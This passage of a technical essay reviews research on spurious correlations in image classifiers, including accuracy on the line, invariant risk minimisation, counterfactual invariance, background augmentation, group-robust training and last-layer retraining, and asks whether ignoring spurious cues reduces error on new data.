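Miller and colleagues found a much more regular relationship between classifiers' test accuracy and their accuracy on new data than one might expect if spurious cues often caused large errors there. In that case, some of the classifiers with the highest test accuracy might do badly on new data. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and measured each model's accuracy on the training distribution and on a new one. They converted the accuracies with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64, and then plotted one against the other.

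When each model's accuracy on new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points lay close to a straight line on many datasets. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved its point along the line instead of off it. Accuracy was typically lower on the new data, but accuracy on the original data predicted it well.

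A simple theory reproduces the pattern. Let each of two classes be a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. In the new distribution, the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier that doesn't depend on this direction, Miller and colleagues prove that

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy),

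with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5%, and one of 90% becomes about 81.5%.

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier uses, so a shift along it has little effect on the result. Reversing a spurious correlation, however, moves the data along the direction that a classifier like A uses. The theorem does not cover this case, and Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can break down if someone chooses the direction to suit the models.

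They also found exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy on Camelyon17's training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. For wildlife cameras, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

### Can such a benchmark test for spurious cues?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many benchmarks show this pattern because relying on spurious cues doesn't hurt accuracy enough on their new data. Such a benchmark can't show whether a training method protects against spurious cues.

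A small example makes the argument concrete. In 90% of pictures the animal is clear, and two classifiers both label it correctly. In the other 10% it is hidden. One classifier then follows the background and the other guesses:

| Share of animals on their usual background | Follows the background | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training distribution) | 99.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 98% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
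| 20% | 92% | 95% |

When the share of animals on their usual background falls from 95% to 80%, the correlation is weaker, but using the background still helps, so the classifier with the higher test accuracy also does better on the new data. The order reverses only when the share falls below half. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) identifies similar conditions under which a benchmark is reliable. The new data must either reverse the spurious correlations or make the cues a much weaker signal.

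Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for revealing reliance on spurious correlations. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they checked. To improve benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are outside events, such as a pandemic, that change circumstances.

The argument undermines these benchmarks as comparisons between methods, but it doesn't show that models with accuracy on the line don't rely on spurious cues. If every model used the background to the same degree, they could all lose accuracy on new backgrounds but keep the same ranking, and their accuracies would still fall on the line.

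A weak or negative relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that spurious cues are responsible either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features together can make the relation negative. Miller and colleagues also found a weak relation when they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. A linear fit accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. A benchmark without accuracy on the line is a candidate for testing whether classifiers rely on a spurious cue, but the test still requires identifying the cue and changing it.

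Averages can also hide a reversal within a benchmark. In the example above, where 80% of the animals are on their usual background, the classifier that follows the background is more accurate on those pictures (100% to 95%) but less accurate on the rest (90% to 95%). *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* presents a method for finding such subsets in real benchmarks. In the subsets it found, which sometimes contained more than half of the test pictures, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the new data. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from this work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions.

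A search for subsets with a negative relation may find some by chance, so it matters that the researchers describe theirs as semantically coherent. When a subset is coherent, it is easier to guess which cue is responsible for the negative relation, and an intervention can then test the guess.

### Several shifts at once

Images from a new hospital or camera site usually differ from the training images in several ways at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) deliberately combined shifts and tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. In the training data, one attribute, such as the colour of a shape, might match the label in 99% of pictures. Another might lack some of its values, and a third might have very few examples of some values. In the controlled test sets, all combinations of attributes were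 equally common.

Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts grew. The spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder than the other two together, and adding them to it hardly lowered accuracy further. Similarly, Classifier A's accuracy is 50% when coin flips decide the backgrounds, and darkness doesn't lower it further because A doesn't rely on the animals. But darkness lowers Classifier B's accuracy from 95% to 70%. The ranking of the shifts also depends on their strength, however, and a correlation of 99% is very strong.

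Jeon and colleagues also found that methods which helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, whereas Ye's rankings differed between the two kinds. The studies may be compatible, because much of the improvement in Jeon's experiments came from randomly altering the training images and from pretraining on ImageNet, which can both improve object recognition in general. Ye's comparison kept alteration and pretraining largely the same for all methods on a given dataset, so it mainly measured what the specialised methods added.

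Pretraining raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 52.6% to 67.8% on real data from wildlife cameras, satellites and hospitals, where several shifts occur at once. Nobody varied the cues separately in these datasets, so the gain could come from relying less on the camera site or the hospital, or from recognising animals, buildings and tumours better.

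## Whether ignoring spurious cues reduces error on new data

Changing the backgrounds of daytime pictures leaves classifier B's accuracy at 95% but lowers classifier A's to 50% or less. However, a classifier that is unaffected by changes to a spurious cue does not necessarily make fewer mistakes on new data. For example, a classifier that answers "cow" to every picture is unaffected by the background, but it is wrong half the time. A more plausible claim is that the best classifier that ignores the cue makes fewer mistakes on new data than the best one that uses it.

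### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this version precise. Write X(z) for the picture that a scene would have given if its background had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the background if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all backgrounds z and z′,

apart from cases with zero probability. This is stricter than a flip rate of zero, because the classifier's confidence has to stay the same as well as its answer.

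The effect of invariance depends on how the data were generated. In anti-causal data, the label helps produce the input, as an animal helps produce its photograph. In causal data, the input helps produce the label, as when the text of a product review determines how many readers vote it helpful. Veitch and colleagues also separate the parts of an input by what influences them. In a photograph, the cow's outline depends on the animal but not the ground, while the colour of the sand depends on the ground but not the animal. Hoofprints depend on both, since cows and camels leave different prints but neither leaves clear ones on grass. An invariant classifier can use the outline but not the sand's colour or the hoofprints.

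Ordinary data contain only one version of each scene, so we can't use them to check directly whether a classifier is invariant, but we can check for some consequences of invariance. In anti-causal data, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of the background among pictures with the same label. B meets this condition, since it outputs "cow" for 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the cows on sand. In causal data where a hidden common cause links the cue to the label, the output must be independent of the cue across all examples. B would fail that test, since most of the animals on grass are cows and it therefore outputs "cow" for 90.5% of the pictures on grass and only 9.5% of those on sand. Training B to pass this second test, which is the wrong one for anti-causal data, would force it to misclassify animals.

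Veitch and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalizes the classifier for breaking whichever condition fits the data. Computing this penalty requires the value of the cue for each training example. A classifier can satisfy the condition without being invariant, for example if a new background changes equal numbers of answers in each direction. The penalty can also discourage differences that the background didn't cause. For example, B's outputs may differ between cows on sand and cows on grass only because the cows are at different distances from the camera.

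Their main theorem assumes that the training distribution and the new one have the same causal structure and label proportions, and differ only in the common cause or the selection that links the cue to the label. For anti-causal data, and for squared error or log loss, they prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss in training also has the lowest average loss of any invariant classifier on the new distribution. For causal data, the result requires further assumptions. The cue must add nothing to the prediction except through its non-causal link with the label, and if that link comes from a common cause, the core features and the common cause must contribute additively to the label.

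The guarantee does not compare invariant classifiers with other classifiers. If the correlation stays at 95%, a classifier that uses the background may beat every invariant one. Veitch and colleagues prove a stronger result only for worst-case performance across the permitted distributions. By that measure, the best invariant classifier is the best of all classifiers, provided that features like the hoofprints add no information once the outline and the ground are known, and that every background occurs with at least two labels. If either condition fails, an invariant classifier may discard information that would have helped on every permitted distribution.

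The night photographs fall outside the theorem altogether, because darkness changes how an animal looks and not just where it stands.

The experiments use text. In one, the sentiment of a product review matched its helpfulness label in 30% of the training examples. When the two matched in 80% of new reviews, an ordinary model did worse than guessing. Models trained with the penalty suited to the data's causal direction were much more accurate on the new reviews, but somewhat less accurate on the training distribution. On anti-causal reviews, the penalty meant for causal data made models more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

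### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, does not need anyone to record the cue. It needs training data from several sources in which the cue's correlation with the label differs. They test it with handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label says whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers reverse it at random for a quarter of the pictures, so shape is right only 75% of the time. They then choose the colours as follows:

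| Source | Shape indicates the label | Colour indicates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

Colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time across the two training sources combined, so ordinary training favours it. A network that used only colour would score 10% on the test images.

IRM splits the network into a part Φ, which turns a picture into a representation, and a classifier w on top. It minimizes total loss on the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every source. Colour fails this condition because the best confidence to place in it is 0.8 in source 1 and 0.9 in source 2, so no single classifier is optimal in both. Shape meets it because the best confidence is 0.75 in each.

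The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1,

where Rₑ is the average loss in source e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is now a single number that multiplies the network's scores. The penalty is large if making all the scores slightly bigger or smaller would lower the loss in that source. A network that trusted colour with a confidence of 0.85 would do better with smaller scores in source 1 and bigger ones in source 2, so it incurs a penalty in both.

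Ignoring colour reduces test error on the coloured digits. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) reports a test accuracy of 27.9% for ordinary training and 69.7% for IRM. A network given only greyscale digits reached 72.1%, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour.

The gains are much smaller on other benchmarks. On PACS, Eastwood and colleagues found that IRM scored within about a point of ordinary training on each of the four image styles. IRM also had no advantage in OoD-Bench's ranking.

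IRM also requires the correlation between the spurious cue and the label to differ between training sources. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, it would have satisfied the invariance condition and been more accurate than shape. For the same reason, two random halves of one dataset cannot serve as the sources. The proof that invariance in the training sources extends to new ones covers only linear models, and the number of sources it requires grows with the number of dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version for nonlinear networks, though in their experiments a few sources were often enough.

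### Changing the training images

A more direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 pictures whose objects they had pasted onto random backgrounds. They put the improvement on random backgrounds at 17.3 points, though their full results, shown here, make it nearly 18:

| Training pictures | Originals | Same-class background | Random background | Background of the next class |
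|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| About four times as many originals | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% |

Training on images with random backgrounds nearly eliminated the background gap, which was 20 points for the network trained on the same number of original images. But accuracy on the original images fell by 13 points. Some of that drop comes from losing a useful cue, and some probably comes from poor cut-outs, which the researchers removed only from the test set.

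The bottom row fits least well with the idea that ignoring a cue reduces error. That network still had a background gap of 14 points, yet it beat the invariant network on random backgrounds and matched it when every background pointed to a wrong class. The benefit of training on more animals outweighed the harm from relying on backgrounds. The comparison is unequal because nobody trained a network on the larger set with random backgrounds, and that network might have beaten both. Still, the results show that a low flip rate is a poor substitute for recognising the object well.

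Experiments on texture point the same way, although an object's own texture isn't clearly a spurious cue. Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on stylised copies, in which style transfer had replaced the textures. Shape bias is the share of cue-conflict pictures that a network classifies by shape. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs:

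| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylised pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The network in the last row had the lowest shape bias of the three but was more accurate than the ordinary network on both new datasets.

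Another way to break a correlation is to change the core feature and keep the cue, for example by replacing a cow with a camel on the same pasture. Researchers have mostly done this with text, where they call the result counterfactually augmented data. People edit each document just enough to reverse its label. A negative review of a horror film becomes a positive one that still contains the word "horror", so the word doesn't predict the label when both versions are in the data.

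Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the effect with a linear model. A hidden cause influences both a core feature and a cue, but only the core feature influences the label. If the core feature is observed exactly, the cue gets no weight. If every coefficient and variance is 1, adding noise with variance 1 to the observed core feature lowers its weight from 1 to 0.6 and raises the cue's weight from 0 to 0.2. Similarly, blurring the cow in an image makes the background more useful for classification. Setting the core feature by intervention removes its correlation with the cue, so the cue gets no weight even if the noise remains.

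The researchers tested the idea by replacing words with noise before training. A simple classifier trained on 1,700 film reviews scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the words that people had identified as expressing the sentiment lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, so those words had helped only on film reviews. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the other words lowered accuracy on new datasets too, by 2.3 to 5.5 points. Removing the incidental words therefore did not reliably improve accuracy on new data, even in experiments designed to favour it.

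### Group-robust training and retraining the last layer

Group-robust training, or Group DRO, keeps the original images but changes the training objective. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, so training focuses on the groups where the cue is misleading. It requires the cue's value for every training and validation image.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer may be enough. Their networks had usually learned to detect the core feature, but the last layer, which turns the detected features into a score for each label, gave too much weight to the cue. They therefore train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set in which every group is the same size. To use more of the data, they fit the last layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

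They tested the premise on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked if the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

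On the two standard image benchmarks, the methods compare as follows, with averages weighted by group size in the training data:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
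| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified, using those images as a proxy for the rare groups. It needs labels for the spurious cue only on the validation images, to choose hyperparameters.

All three remedies greatly raise worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy by two to seven points. Ordinary training is therefore still preferable when new images are expected to contain the groups in the same proportions as the training data. The benefit of the remedies also mostly disappears when the new data differ in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on random backgrounds. This clearly improved accuracy on objects with new backgrounds but helped little on ImageNet-R, where backgrounds are not the main change.

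### Five methods with very little data

These benchmarks provide plenty of pictures from the rare groups for choosing settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods under harsher conditions. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training pictures, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with 2 in each rare group. The cues were the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark on portraits, gender, and the colours that two hospitals' equipment gave to tissue samples. The ninth dataset contained real pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with maturity but doesn't define it.

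Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, the experiments included two methods that find a direction in the network's internal activity corresponding to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a generator edits each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited picture is added to the training set with its original label.

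Averaged over the nine datasets, the mean accuracy across groups was:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 84.1% |

CFKD was the best method on six of the nine datasets, but Bender helped to develop it, and the comparison gave it an advantage. Its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert, and no other method had access to such knowledge. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because, to keep the data equal, Delzer and Bender reused 32 training pictures for it in most cases. The network usually classified these perfectly already, which left hardly any loss to reduce. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining came second. Each rare group had only two validation pictures, so the choice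 of settings was unreliable for every method that depended on them.

All the methods except CFKD require cue labels for at least some pictures. Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had exposed the padding around the aeroplanes, but this worked well only for background brightness. It failed completely for gender, where some clusters grouped pictures by the colour behind the person instead. With inferred labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC did worse than no correction.

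The remedies differ in what they ask of the developer:

| Remedy | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | The object's position, and the suspicion that backgrounds matter |
| Counterfactually augmented data | An edited copy of each example with the opposite label |
| IRM | The source of each example |
| Penalty for counterfactual invariance, Group DRO | The cue's value for every training example |
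| Last-layer retraining, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | The cue's value for a smaller set |
| Just Train Twice | The cue's value for the validation examples |
| CFKD | An image generator and a reliable judge of its pictures |

For the tissue samples, Delzer and Bender tested on the same two hospitals as in training, with the groups balanced. This measures a method's accuracy when the cue no longer correlates with the label, which is close to accuracy under intervention, but it doesn't measure accuracy at a new hospital. Eastwood and colleagues used the standard version of the same tissue collection, which does test on a new hospital, and found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well once properly tuned.

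### Using the cue again in a new place

Eastwood and colleagues object to discarding spurious cues. In the coloured digits test set, colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, so a classifier that reversed the cue could score about 90%, compared with at most 75% using shape alone. However, it is difficult to learn which way the cue points without any labels from the new data.

Their solution uses a classifier based on stable features to label the new pictures roughly. Suppose the animals in a set of photographs are so distant that a classifier using only the animal is right 70% of the time, for cows and camels alike. In a new region, 90% of the animals on sand are cows. The animal classifier will say "cow" for

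0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the pictures on sand. This understates the truth because the rough labels contain errors, but the errors have a known rate. If ε₁ is the rough labels' accuracy on cows and ε₀ their accuracy on camels, then

P(cow | sand) = (P(rough label is "cow" | sand) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

which gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.9. The classifier has learned that sand now indicates a cow, without a single correct label from the region. It then combines the evidence from the animal and the ground by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of a cow overall.

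Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled pictures, this method approaches the best possible classifier for the new place. The proof assumes that the stable features keep the same relation to the label and predict it better than chance, and that the confidence of those predictions is accurate. It also assumes that the stable features and the cue are independent among pictures with the same label, which would fail if cows on sand were photographed from further away than cows on grass.

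This adjustment raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test pictures. On the sketches in PACS, the method scored 71.8% against 65.4% for ordinary training, but only about 2 points of the 6-point gain came from adjusting to the new pictures. It performed well even on one artificial dataset that violated the independence condition, and the researchers don't fully know why.

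A classifier adapted like this relies on the ground again. Its out-of-distribution error is low, but if someone moved a camel onto the sand, the classifier would probably label it a cow.

### Causal features in tables

Evidence against the inference also comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts, such as a person's age and occupation. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt reported that predictors using all available features did better across domains than predictors restricted to causal features.

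We might expect something similar with images, partly because the same arithmetic applies. A cue will lower the error in a new place if its association with the label largely holds there, and the benchmarks with accuracy on the line suggest that such cues are common.

But "causal feature" means something different for tables and photographs. In a table, it means a cause of the thing to be predicted, so a disease predictor restricted to causes would have to ignore symptoms, which are effects. Symptoms can be excellent evidence, and their relation to the disease may be very stable. In a photograph, everything visible is an effect, including the outline of the cow, so a classifier restricted to causes of the label would have no visible features to use, and nobody proposes one. Discarding symptoms is therefore more like discarding the cow's outline than discarding the sand. The result is strong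 evidence against using only causes, but much weaker evidence against ignoring backgrounds.

### When ignoring a cue pays

For the distant animals, the accuracy of a classifier that follows the background equals the share of animals on their usual ground. B, which uses only the animal, is right 70% of the time. If 80% of the animals in a new place are on their usual ground, ignoring the background lowers accuracy by 10 points. It raises accuracy only when the share is below 70%. For animals close to the camera, which B identifies 95% of the time, ignoring the background helps whenever the share is below 95%. Better recognition of the core feature therefore reduces the accuracy lost by ignoring the background, and a remedy that harms this recognition, as poor cut-outs may, can cancel the benefit.

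The core feature also has to remain recognisable in the new place for ignoring the background to reduce error. If fog cut the animal-only classifier's accuracy to 55%, a classifier that followed the background would do better unless the correlation between background and animal had almost vanished.

Whether ignoring a spurious cue reduces error depends largely on what the developer can learn about the new data. A large batch of unlabelled pictures from one place may let the classifier relearn how to use the cue, which can produce less error than either ignoring the cue or trusting it as before. The classifier can't do this with single pictures from unknown places, so the worst-case guarantee of Veitch and colleagues becomes more relevant.

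Average error may not be the right measure either. A hospital might reasonably prefer a collapsed-lung classifier that ignores chest tubes, even if it makes more errors overall, because it could work better for patients who have not yet been treated.
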